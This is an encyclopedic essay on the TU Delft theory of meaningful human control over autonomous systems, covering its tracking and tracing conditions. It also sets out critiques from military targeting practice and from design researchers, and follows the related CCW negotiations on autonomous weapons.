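# Criticisms of the TU Delft concept of meaningful human control, and the replies

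## From campaign phrase to the Delft account, 2013 to 2018

Meaningful human control over an autonomous system is control that is more than nominal and keeps people responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), turned the phrase into a theory meant to cover self-driving cars and other machines as well as weapons. Critics have since objected that this Delft account misses how armed forces select targets, is too vague to guide design, and is wrong to test control by whether a system responds to human reasons.

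### A demand without a theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK policy by the British campaign group Article 36. A minister had promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the evidence of its own sensors as a small technical step, and as lawful if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. A promise of "human control" could cover such an aircraft, because someone always sets some parameters of a mission. Article 36 wanted a promise that excluded it, so it asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

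The group named three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for choosing a particular object, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. In the group's view, one attack may involve several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require fresh thought about target and context.

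States took to the phrase more readily than to a ban. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, explain that states liked it because it left room for some autonomy in weapons, made sense to people without technical training, and spared negotiators the old dispute over how to define "autonomy". The phrase also lost precision as it spread. In 2014 UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, told diplomats that "meaningful" served mainly to signal that the concept still needed a collective definition.

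An open term can be useful in a negotiation, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that without a detailed theory of meaningful human control, policy-makers and designers do not know which regulations and design guidelines follow from it. Roff and Moyes had listed elements of control, such as predictable technology and timely human action, but had not defined it. There was also no good way to judge between rival proposals, such as the demand by Peter Asaro and others that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

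The theory also had to deal with responsibility gaps, which are harms caused with an autonomous system for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Putting a person "in the loop" does not close the gap by itself. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on helps cause what follows, but has neither the information nor the options to steer it. A state could still decree that this person is responsible, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A decree that ignores these requirements may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

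### Guidance control

Philosophers of free will have long asked what sort of control makes a person responsible for an action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed their answer from compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if all those actions have ordinary causes. They took no side in the wider debate, but the choice suits their purpose. If responsibility required a uniquely human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine might seem to end responsibility at once. And there would be no responsibility for a designer to preserve if, as some sceptics believe, nobody is ever responsible for anything.

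They used John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory from *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In this theory, a person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to it (roughly, the process by which the person comes to act) is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates "moderately" with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz and would not stop for $100 but would for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, her behaviour would follow no sane pattern, and she would fail the test. If she would stop for $1,000 or more, and for other incentives of similar weight, she passes, even if she would go on dancing after hearing that her mother was badly hurt, while admitting that she ought to stop. A stricter standard would excuse everyone who knowingly does wrong, since such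 people by definition recognise a good reason but are not moved by it.

A person owns the mechanism only if she has taken responsibility for it. This means she sees that her choices have effects in the world, accepts that others may praise or blame her for them, and believes both things on proper evidence. Brainwashing breaks this condition, but tossing a coin to settle an important matter does not, because the person tossing it knows that the method is random and cannot afterwards blame the coin.

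Fischer and Ravizza test whether the mechanism behind an action responds to reasons, rather than whether the whole person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Frank, who plays the banjo because he wants to, while a demon stands by, ready to make him play if he wavers. Frank could not have done otherwise, but the process that moved him would have responded to a good reason to stop if the demon had not been there, and that is enough for guidance control. Because the theory tests a mechanism, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could extend it to autonomous systems. They proposed counting such a system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so that the test applies to the whole socio-technical system, which includes the device and its users, designers, rules, training and surroundings. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, and ownership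 becomes the tracing condition.

### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, published in 1981. Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and justified and still fall short of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's match too. The fan is right, and had good grounds, but did not know, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore required two conditionals to hold between a person S and a proposition P:

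- If P were not the case, S would not believe that P.
- If P were the case, S would believe that P.

The subjunctive "were" does the work. Both sentences concern what would happen across a range of situations, including ones that never arise.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs without error, but it was sorting by snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures it had learned from and not in the husky pictures. Here P is "the animal is a wolf". Given a husky in the snow, the classifier would answer "wolf" although P is false, so the first conditional fails. Given a wolf on green grass, it would answer "husky" although P is true, so the second fails too. Its perfect record depended on which pictures it happened to be given. To track wolves, it would have to answer correctly across a great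 variety of backgrounds. Probabilistic systems can pass this test, though someone has to decide how reliable they must be for a given purpose.

The tracking condition requires a system to get the facts right and to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. The system does not need a general capacity for moral understanding. If a commander will not attack because children are at the target, for example, the system has to register whether children are there. If the figures turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and the system's behaviour has to change with them. A system that fails the condition resembles a person acting under a phobia or a potent drug, because a human mind causes the behaviour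 but does not rationally govern it.

### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons at the moment of impact. We blame the driver anyway, because responsibility traces back to an earlier, sober choice to drink before driving. It can also trace back to someone else who tampered with the brakes or drugged the driver's tea.

The standard example involves one person and no intelligent machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to extend the idea to many people and to devices that act between them, and they did so with the example of an airline pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency, and a pilot who neglects the check may be responsible for what follows. But no pilot can inspect everything, so responsibility may trace back to engineers,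 inspectors or mechanics who failed to do their part. Designers are obliged to build systems that users can check in this way without undue difficulty.

The resulting condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects, given their role.

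### Two test cases

In the first case, the programmers of an autonomous weapon clearly understand its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will take the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs but, through lack of training or experience, overrate the machine. Nobody intends any misuse. Together, the programmers and commanders have all the understanding that the condition requires, but a single person must have both parts of it, and none does. Tracing therefore fails, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

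That verdict is somewhat stricter than the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it. Their wording requires only that someone be *in a position* to understand that others may blame them, and a programmer who knows the weapon well could presumably work that out. In discussing the case, however, they ask for actual awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related difficulty for Fischer and Ravizza. If people are responsible only when they see themselves as responsible, then those who fail to see it appear to escape responsibility, although that failure is often part of what they are guilty of. The Delft condition is easier to defend as a guide to prevention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is for more than finding a culprit afterwards, since it requires someone in the chain to be able and motivated to stop the harm beforehand.

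In the second case, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. She uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and succeeds. The tracing condition clearly holds, because she understands both the weapon and her own position. More surprisingly, the tracking condition also holds. The weapon ignores many morally important facts, but it responds to the features of the world she wants it to, and it serves her reasons, wrong as they are. The system therefore counts as under meaningful human control, and the commander is culpable for a deliberate crime.

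The same weapon can therefore be in or out of control depending on who deploys it. If the commander means to obey the law, the weapon fails the tracking condition because it cannot follow her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this openly. Control in their sense is necessary for a system to be morally good, but it does not guarantee good conduct or protect against evil controllers. That is defensible if the aim is to keep someone answerable, but more awkward for campaigners who hoped that the phrase would also keep civilians safe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also introduce tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions of control, yet they treat meeting both as sufficient when they judge that a commander who pursues advantage is in control. Calling her pursuit of advantage a "moral reason" also raises the question of which kind of reason counts, which became a separate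 dispute from 2022.

### Whose reasons, and what to design

The people whose reasons a system tracks may be its designers, programmers, policy-makers or legislators instead of its operators. A self-driving car, for example, should always comply with the traffic rules set by a public authority, and sometimes with unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not with one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. A car that will not exceed the speed limit for an impatient owner can therefore be under meaningful human control, though not the owner's.

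Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven decline to settle in advance which people and which reasons are relevant. The answer depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. They admit that two people who accept the tracking condition could still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it, because they disagree about the norms the machine should follow. This keeps the theory general enough to cover both missiles and cars, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to the designers the theory was supposed to guide. The later complaint that the theory is vague starts from this problem.

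Designers can change more than the device itself. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, engineers can improve the car or give it a separate lane to keep it away from them. Designers can also shape institutions, using training and licensing to make sure that drivers are able and motivated to take over when a system requires it. Delft researchers later tried to turn these suggestions into engineering practice.

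The Delft account departed from the campaign that produced the idea. Article 36 had required an operator's positive action to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven held that a person can be in control of an attack from far away and long before it starts. In this they sided with Roorda, who had defended NATO's targeting procedures as a means of control, though they doubted that existing procedures would be enough. They agreed with the campaigners about the weapons of the time. They argued that a robot free to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control, because it could not follow the reasoning about necessity, discrimination and proportionality required by international law.

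Also in 2018, TU Delft launched AiTech, a research programme on designing systems under meaningful human control. According to TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence*, its leaders included van den Hoven and the computer scientist Inald Lagendijk, and it had €2 million for eight postdoctoral researchers from four faculties. Giulio Mecacci, who had commented on a draft of the 2018 paper, later wrote with Santoni de Sio about responsibility gaps. David Abbink and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert both worked in AiTech, and TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) names them, with Arkady Zgonnikov, as directors of the centre that now continues the work.

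## The objection from military targeting, from 2015

Armed forces had procedures for choosing targets long before anyone asked for meaningful human control, and two researchers in Amsterdam complained that the debate on autonomous weapons ignored those procedures. Mark Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that NATO's existing procedure could keep an autonomous weapon under control with no operator at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answered him in their 2018 paper. Merel Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, made the broader complaint that diplomats looked for control in the relation between a weapon and its operator, while in practice a whole organisation exercises it.

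### How NATO chooses and attacks a target

The targeting process is the series of steps by which armed forces choose, check, approve, attack and assess targets. In NATO it starts when the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, gives a joint force commander military goals and approved sets of targets, such as enemy ground forces or electric power. A commander who wants to attack something outside these sets has to ask the council first. The six phases that follow this guidance overlap and repeat in practice.

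1. **Goals.** The commander's staff turn the political guidance into concrete tasks and desired effects.
2. **Target development.** Analysts study how the enemy's systems fit together, which can take months, and look for points where an attack would serve the goals. Other staff check the intelligence and ask whether each target is lawful, politically sensitive or close to civilians. A board that includes legal and political advisers discusses the results, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each target.
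3. **Capabilities.** Specialists work out which weapons would achieve the effect and estimate the collateral damage. At this point they should reject any weapon, autonomous or not, that could not lawfully be used against the target.
4. **Assignment.** The commander gives final approval, matches weapons to targets and passes the task to a unit, with any restrictions.
5. **Planning and execution.** The unit repeats the earlier steps in more detail, and its commander approves the mission. The crew then goes through a shorter cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.
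6. **Assessment.** Staff judge whether the attack had the intended effect, and the answer feeds back into the first phase.

When a target appears unexpectedly, forces go through the same steps faster, in a process called dynamic targeting. Someone with the authority to approve the attack must still approve it.

### Roorda's argument and the Delft answer

Roorda first argued that, under the law of armed conflict, attacks must be lawful, and people can ensure this through the weapon's own abilities or through the way they use it. The law does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians, or to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. He therefore thought it irrelevant whether robots will ever be able to make such judgements.

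The key moment in his argument is the last one at which a person can still influence the violence. For a sniper, this is when they pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it is when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a machine that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires on those it recognises, it is when someone launches the machine. Whoever lets the attack pass this point must be convinced that its effects will stay within the law and the orders. This requires knowing the present situation, how the weapon will behave, how the situation may change before the weapon takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the rules demand.

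A commander who is not convinced has to postpone, cancel or narrow the attack. She can shrink the area, shorten the time between launch and effect, exclude targets that resemble nearby civilian objects, or set up a perimeter so that the situation does not change. With such limits, a weapon that is poor at telling targets apart might be lawful in an uncluttered place. (Nathan Wood later based his argument on limits set before launch.) Roorda thought the campaigners' concept of meaningful human control was redundant given existing law and the procedures that implement it, because the elements of control its supporters listed apply to every weapon.

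Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted much of this. They agreed that a commander can control an attack from a distance, and that rules and institutions help make someone a fair target of blame, because what people answer for depends partly on the duties others recognise them as having. They read Roorda as arguing that correct procedure leaves no responsibility gap, because either the weapon operates where it behaves as the commander intends, or the commander is to blame for sending it somewhere else.

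Their objection is that a procedure can assign responsibility to a commander who is in no position to carry it. The tracing condition calls for one person who can understand both the weapon and their own answerability for it. To show how demanding the first half is, they took a list from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider:

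- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with those of human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be in the area;
- its ability to comply with the law in that particular battlespace;
- whether the mission may require closer human supervision;
- whether the general or the staff could switch it off immediately;
- how robust its software is, and whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over;
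- how much technical, operational and legal training its operators or monitors have, if it has any.

An official duty to weigh all this does not give a commander the ability to do it, and the military advantage of speed may tempt forces to accept less human judgement. The second half can also fail, because people who rely on computers for their decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences. A commander with too little training and experience may therefore not see the weapon's acts as her own, even under a strict legal duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that current practices will not be enough for every future weapon, but left open the possibility that better technology and institutions could be enough.

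Roorda had seen part of this problem. He wrote that commanders need reasonable familiarity with how a weapon would respond, and that this is harder to gain when the weapon runs on millions of lines of code. He also noted that, paradoxically, a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one because she understands it less. But this caution protects people only if commanders notice what they do not understand. A commander who overrates the weapon, like the one in the first Delft test case, will feel convinced and launch it.

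The Delft reply is a strong argument against that kind of overconfidence, but it is less fair to Roorda's actual claim that such weapons may be lawful "in many situations". It also offers no evidence that commanders following NATO's process have failed in this way.

### Ekelhof and the F-16

Ekelhof, then a doctoral candidate at VU University Amsterdam, did research for the Dutch defence and foreign ministries. She attended targeting courses, exercises and wargames and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. In August 2018 she described one routine mission in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). She returned to the gap between concept and practice in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

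In the mission, an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud, with GPS-guided bombs. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, weapon recommendations, the aim point and the weather forecast. Higher-level staff have already confirmed that the compound is a lawful target.

During the find, fix and track steps, the pilot mostly has to fly to where the bomb can reach the compound. Cloud hides the compound, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier checks instead of identifying it by eye. In the target step, when forces normally consider law and collateral damage, the pilot only needs to load the coordinates. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may be free to strike without asking for approval again. The computer indicates when to release the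 bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb guides itself to the target. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law, and may be unable to see afterwards what the bomb did.

Ekelhof compared this with Article 36's view that pressing a fire button because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. An ordinary crewed mission may fail that standard. She accepted that one could argue the opposite, since the pilot knowingly releases a particular weapon at a known target. But she thought it more useful to ask how the military organisation keeps control over critical decisions. In her example, people other than the pilot set the objectives, developed the target, estimated the damage and imposed the limits, which she called distributed control. She thought meaningful human control could still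 mark the threshold of acceptable conduct, provided that people apply it to the whole process.

Her approach also covers software that is not part of a weapon, whose influence on targeting is missed in talks that deal only with weapons. One Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, set out to automate the analysis of drone video because analysts were spending 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. Software that picks which images an analyst sees, or labels a figure as a combatant, can affect who goes on the target list even when a person approves every name.

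### What the objection hits

The charge of focusing too narrowly on the operator applies fully to Peter Asaro's demand for a human decision shortly before each attack. It applies less to the group Article 36, whose 2013 requirements also covered planners. It mostly does not apply to the Delft account, whose test covers the whole socio-technical system.

The F-16 case still challenges the two Delft conditions. If families take shelter in the compound after staff have checked it, neither the bomb nor the pilot would detect them, so the tracking condition holds only if someone else is still watching and can call off the attack. The tracing condition is difficult to meet because the work is divided among so many people. Analysts may develop a target before anyone has considered a weapon, and the pilot relies on the briefing. The commander who approves the target and assigns the weapon is the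 most likely to understand enough to meet the condition, but she depends on what everyone else tells her.

Distributed control divides decisions among many people, which creates more chances to catch a mistake but can leave nobody who understands the whole. The Delft account's tracing condition gives a reason to count that as a loss of control, even when everyone has followed the procedure. Ekelhof herself warned that new technology in the chain could lead to a lack of accountability.

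The F-16 mission is also an imperfect guide to autonomous weapons, because people had chosen that compound. An autonomous weapon applies force to whatever matches a general profile, and its user does not choose or even know the specific target, according to a description quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). NATO's procedure, as Roorda explains it, distinguishes a known vehicle at a known place from "enemy vehicles of a certain type". Staff must collect more information about a vehicle in the second group before they can nominate it for attack. A machine that finds and attacks tanks on its own skips this human check on each tank. If commanders replace the check with a single approval at launch, they change the process that was supposed to guarantee control.

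### Two attempts to combine the approaches

In 2021 Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework for comprehensive human oversight of autonomous weapons. They focused on accountability, meaning the obligation to explain one's actions to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. Their framework combines control at three levels: the technical system, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern both. It meets Ekelhof's demand to look beyond the operator, and it adds outsiders who can ask the armed forces for an explanation. But her case study centres on who must check which target before an attack. The framework answers that question only partly at best, because a duty to explain an attack does not assign those checks.

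Also in 2021, the philosopher Steven Umbrello combined Ekelhof's work with the Delft account. He distinguished an operational level of control, where military planners set the limits of a mission, from a design level, where engineers build a system that meets the tracking and tracing conditions. He wanted planners on the design teams because designers need their norms and aims, and the design determines how planners can safely use the weapon. If a weapon killed far more civilians than the plan allowed, investigators would look for the fault in its design as well as in the decision to use it. He concluded that even "full" autonomy is unproblematic when both levels work, because a plan constrains the machine just as it constrains a soldier.

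Umbrello comes closer to answering Ekelhof because he gives her planners a definite role, but his conclusion is less secure. He concedes that the operational level may not be enough for ground weapons that must adapt to changing scenes, where advance planning determines least. He also treats the military organisation as an agent that can be in control, whereas the tracing condition requires at least one human with the right understanding, so an organisation could pass his operational test and still fail the Delft one. Both of his levels concern weapons, so they largely leave out the intelligence software that worried Ekelhof.

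### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Diplomats, meanwhile, began using other terms. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a group of government experts worked on a draft text from 2024 to 2026. In its 2024 comments, Article 36 treated "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" as another name for meaningful human control. In a 2025 working paper for the CCW, a group of states noted growing convergence on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the expert group's *Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025 used that phrase.

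Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) mentioned both phrases and gave more weight to how the text characterises control than to the term. The organisation was more concerned about a deleted passage that had required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. That passage matters more to the Delft account than the adjective, because it comes close to the first half of the tracing condition. The July 2026 draft again contained such a requirement, according to the ICRC (2026), as well as a paragraph on "human judgement and control" with four practical measures.

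The wording changed again at the final session, which ended on 4 September 2026. According to United Nations transcripts, Greece preferred the earlier version of the paragraph but accepted "control and human judgment", and Türkiye stated that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. The group adopted its report by consensus. Later that month, at a United Nations meeting to prepare for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, Austria regretted that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute. Russia wanted to let each state decide the forms and methods of control.

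Some campaigners saw the new wording as a loss. The programme published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, includes a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'". "Meaningful" did fail to become the agreed term among states, but that does not show that the concept is mistaken, since the delegates were negotiating what their governments could accept and did not need to refute tracking or tracing to change the wording. Ekelhof and the Delft philosophers could both endorse the idea that control should fit its context, and both would agree with Türkiye that it need not be constant or direct. But a government could accept the new wording on Türkiye's reading without making sure that any commander understands the weapon, and that would not count as control on the Delft account.

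The review conference in November did not settle the matter. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open.

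## The objection that the concept is vague and hard to design for, from 2020

The 2018 account gave designers two conditions and a few suggestions, but left open whose reasons a system should respond to. Santoni de Sio, who co-wrote it, warned with Giulio Mecacci in 2020 that designers who pick the relevant reasons from a vaguely specified range may choose arbitrarily. Researchers at Delft have since tried to make the conditions usable. The philosophers Scott Robbins and Jovana Davidovic argued in 2023 that people who call for meaningful human control rarely make clear what they mean by it or what they want it for.

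### A scale of reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio started from John Michon's 1985 model in traffic psychology, which divided driving into strategic planning (such as choosing a destination), tactical manoeuvres (such as overtaking) and operational control (such as steering). They thought this model made control too easy to achieve, because someone who only chose the destination would still count as controlling the car in one sense. So they added an idea from the philosophy of action, that one movement can have many explanations at once. For example, a driver might steer right to leave the motorway, to get home and to sleep well before work.

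Their scale orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. A driver's intention to steer now is a proximal reason, and the plan to get home safely is more distal. Social norms and laws are more distal still and usually belong to governments or society rather than the driver. Distal reasons tend to be more complex and to take effect through simpler ones. A reason's place on the scale depends on this order, not on how long the system takes to respond. A person on Earth who steers a vehicle away from a crater on Mars acts on a proximal reason even if the vehicle responds 14 minutes later.

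Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to cars like the Tesla that crashed in 2016, when its "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and the driver died. The car responded to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it could not respond to his distal reason, which was to arrive safely, because it missed the lorry and could not detect that he was unready to take over. If it had detected this earlier, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. They concluded that more automation can sometimes bring more meaningful human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) extends the distinction to AI agents, which may track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones.

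The scale does not determine which reason should take priority. As an example, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered a rule under which a car follows a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. They illustrated it with two drivers who pass the same wreck on a foggy night. Lucy is steering by hand and cannot see the wreck. Her car swerves around it because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to drive straight on. John sees the wreck and knows he ought to help, but he is tired and accelerates. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

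Mecacci and Santoni de Sio did not insist on this rule, and noted that a different one could give more weight to the driver's freedom. Applied strictly, theirs would also make a car obey a bad law over a decent driver. The scale therefore helps designers describe a conflict between reasons, but they still need a moral argument to resolve it. (Herman Veluwenkamp later objected to the kind of reasons that the scale counts.)

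### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) took the concept further towards engineering in *Meaningful human control*. They acknowledged complaints that it is ill-defined, that it ignores the operational context (Ekelhof's complaint) and that it provides no concrete design guidelines. They cited Mecacci and Santoni de Sio for the last complaint, so the criticism came partly from Delft. Their answer, published in a journal in 2023, was four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have.

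They used two imaginary cases. One is a car that drives itself while a human supervises. The other is a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice, and passes every candidate above a threshold the employer sets. Neither the employer nor the candidates get an explanation of the scores.

The first property is a "moral operational design domain". Car engineers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated car can function, such as certain kinds of road. The moral version also covers what the system ought to do. For the hiring system, designers might have to record that the employer wants less discrimination and that applicants want a say in how they present themselves, and then keep the software within limits consistent with both.

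The second property is that people and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. Words like "teamwork" and "creativity" mean different things in different jobs. If the applicant, the employer and the scoring algorithm use different definitions of competence, the system cannot respond properly to anyone's reasons.

The third is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager may have the final say over who gets a job, but if she only signs the list the software produces, her authority does little to help her fulfil her responsibility.

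The fourth property is an explicit link between what the system does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for that decision, and investigators should later be able to find the decisions behind any outcome. For example, if the automated car recognises an accident and pulls over, it should remind the driver of the duty to help. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition.

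The properties help a design team ask better questions and connect those questions to methods that engineers already know, such as geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a permitted area. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard the properties as necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the case. They also concede that the properties "do not immediately translate to concrete design guidelines", which was one of the complaints they had set out to answer.

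### Robbins and the many meanings

Robbins wrote his doctoral thesis at Delft, on machine learning in counter-terrorism, and later moved to Bonn. In 2023 he analysed the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word to show how many kinds of control people can lose while they concentrate on one. He was not trying to find the phrase's true meaning.

"Meaningful" may describe the human. A child is not a suitable supervisor for an automated car, and a philosopher is not a suitable person to check software that reads X-rays. It may also describe the control. Tesla tells drivers to be ready to take over at any moment, but Robbins cites research in which drivers needed 8 to 15 seconds on average to understand the situation after an alert. Or it may describe what is controlled, such as judgements about what is good or beautiful, which Robbins thinks people should not leave to opaque software.

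"Human" may describe a style of control, as when chess commentators distinguish a human move from an "engine move". It may instead identify who has control, who could be the designer, the operator, the government or the person subject to the system. As an example of the last, Robbins describes riding his bicycle and trying to catch a driver's eye before he crosses the car's path. He loses that bit of control when software is driving.

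"Control" has at least five possible objects:

- **The training data.** One skin-cancer detector learned from 2,436 images with a recorded skin colour, of which only 10 showed darker skin.
- **The inputs.** Hiring software that reads social media may pick up signs that a woman plans to have children, which employers are not allowed to ask about.
- **The outputs.** A government might forbid software to label people as high-risk.
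- **The limits of use.** Factories keep people away from industrial robots, and other systems may need similar boundaries.
- **The good life.** Schoolchildren might learn to force a smile so that software counts them as engaged.

Robbins gives the example of Eyal Weizman, who runs the research organisation Forensic Architecture and lost his permission to enter the United States after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The official handling the case did not know why, and said that finding out would require 15 years of detailed travel history. The official was formally in control but had no information with which to check the label. Weizman could contest it only by giving up his privacy and that of his contacts.

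Robbins then criticised the Delft account directly, calling it a "very narrow" interpretation. He classed it under human-like *style* because its tracking condition requires a system to respond to "human moral reasons", which a machine might do without any person taking part in a particular decision. He therefore linked the account to machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that reason morally, a project he is sceptical about.

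The objection has some merit, because the Delft account allows a system to act with nobody involved at the time, and "human moral reasons" could mean the sort of reasons that humans have. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio refer to the reasons of relevant human agents, and on that reading the control belongs to those people and not to the machine. They had also answered the point about machine ethics in 2020, before Robbins made it. They argued that a system can respond to reasons because people inside it do, or because someone has designed it well, so the device itself does not have to understand morality.

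The larger problem is that Robbins quotes only the tracking condition at this point and leaves out the tracing condition, which requires a responsible person. In a passage quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that systems are under control if no relevant person understands and endorses them, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". A machine with perfect moral judgement but no responsible human behind it would therefore fail the tracing condition. The 2018 account also counts designers and legislators among the people whose reasons matter, so it is not narrow about who can have control. It even handles the visa case, because the tracing condition is not met if nobody in the chain could understand what the algorithm was doing.

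Robbins's point about subjects still holds, however. A car can take account of cyclists because its designers and the traffic laws require it to, but this protects cyclists without giving them any control. Even if an engineer had fully understood why the algorithm flagged Weizman, Weizman might still have had no way to contest the result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that a hiring system without feedback makes it harder for candidates to represent themselves, but they do not work out how much control a candidate should have.

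### Control for what purpose?

Davidovic's objection is that people argue about who should have control, and when, before they say what the control is for. She aimed this at the debate in general, giving Roff and Moyes and Ekelhof as examples, and did not discuss the Delft account. She distinguished five purposes, each of which leads to a different design:

- **Safety and precision.** Evidence about what works should decide where to place a person. Against a fast missile attack, human control may not even be possible.
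- **Responsibility and accountability.** Someone must answer for the outcome, but that person may be a developer, a buyer or a commander.
- **Morality and dignity.** If being killed by a machine violates human dignity, a person has to make the last decision before the death.
- **Democratic engagement and consent.** A prisoner, for example, needs to understand a parole score well enough to challenge it.
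- **Institutional stability.** Sometimes the appearance of control is enough to maintain trust, as with a back-up driver who reassures pedestrians without making the car safer.

A measure can serve one of these purposes without serving another. For example, a law that made the owner of a weapon liable for everything it does would give victims someone to hold responsible but would do nothing for dignity.

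The Delft account has an implicit answer, since its main purpose is to keep people responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already divided that purpose in 2021, when they distinguished four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to others why they acted, because they relied on a system they do not understand. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens, as in Weizman's case. In an active responsibility gap, designers or users are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it.

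This covers Davidovic's second purpose in more detail than she does, and it touches on safety and democratic engagement. It has no obvious place for dignity. The Delft account exists largely to rule out the mere appearance of control.

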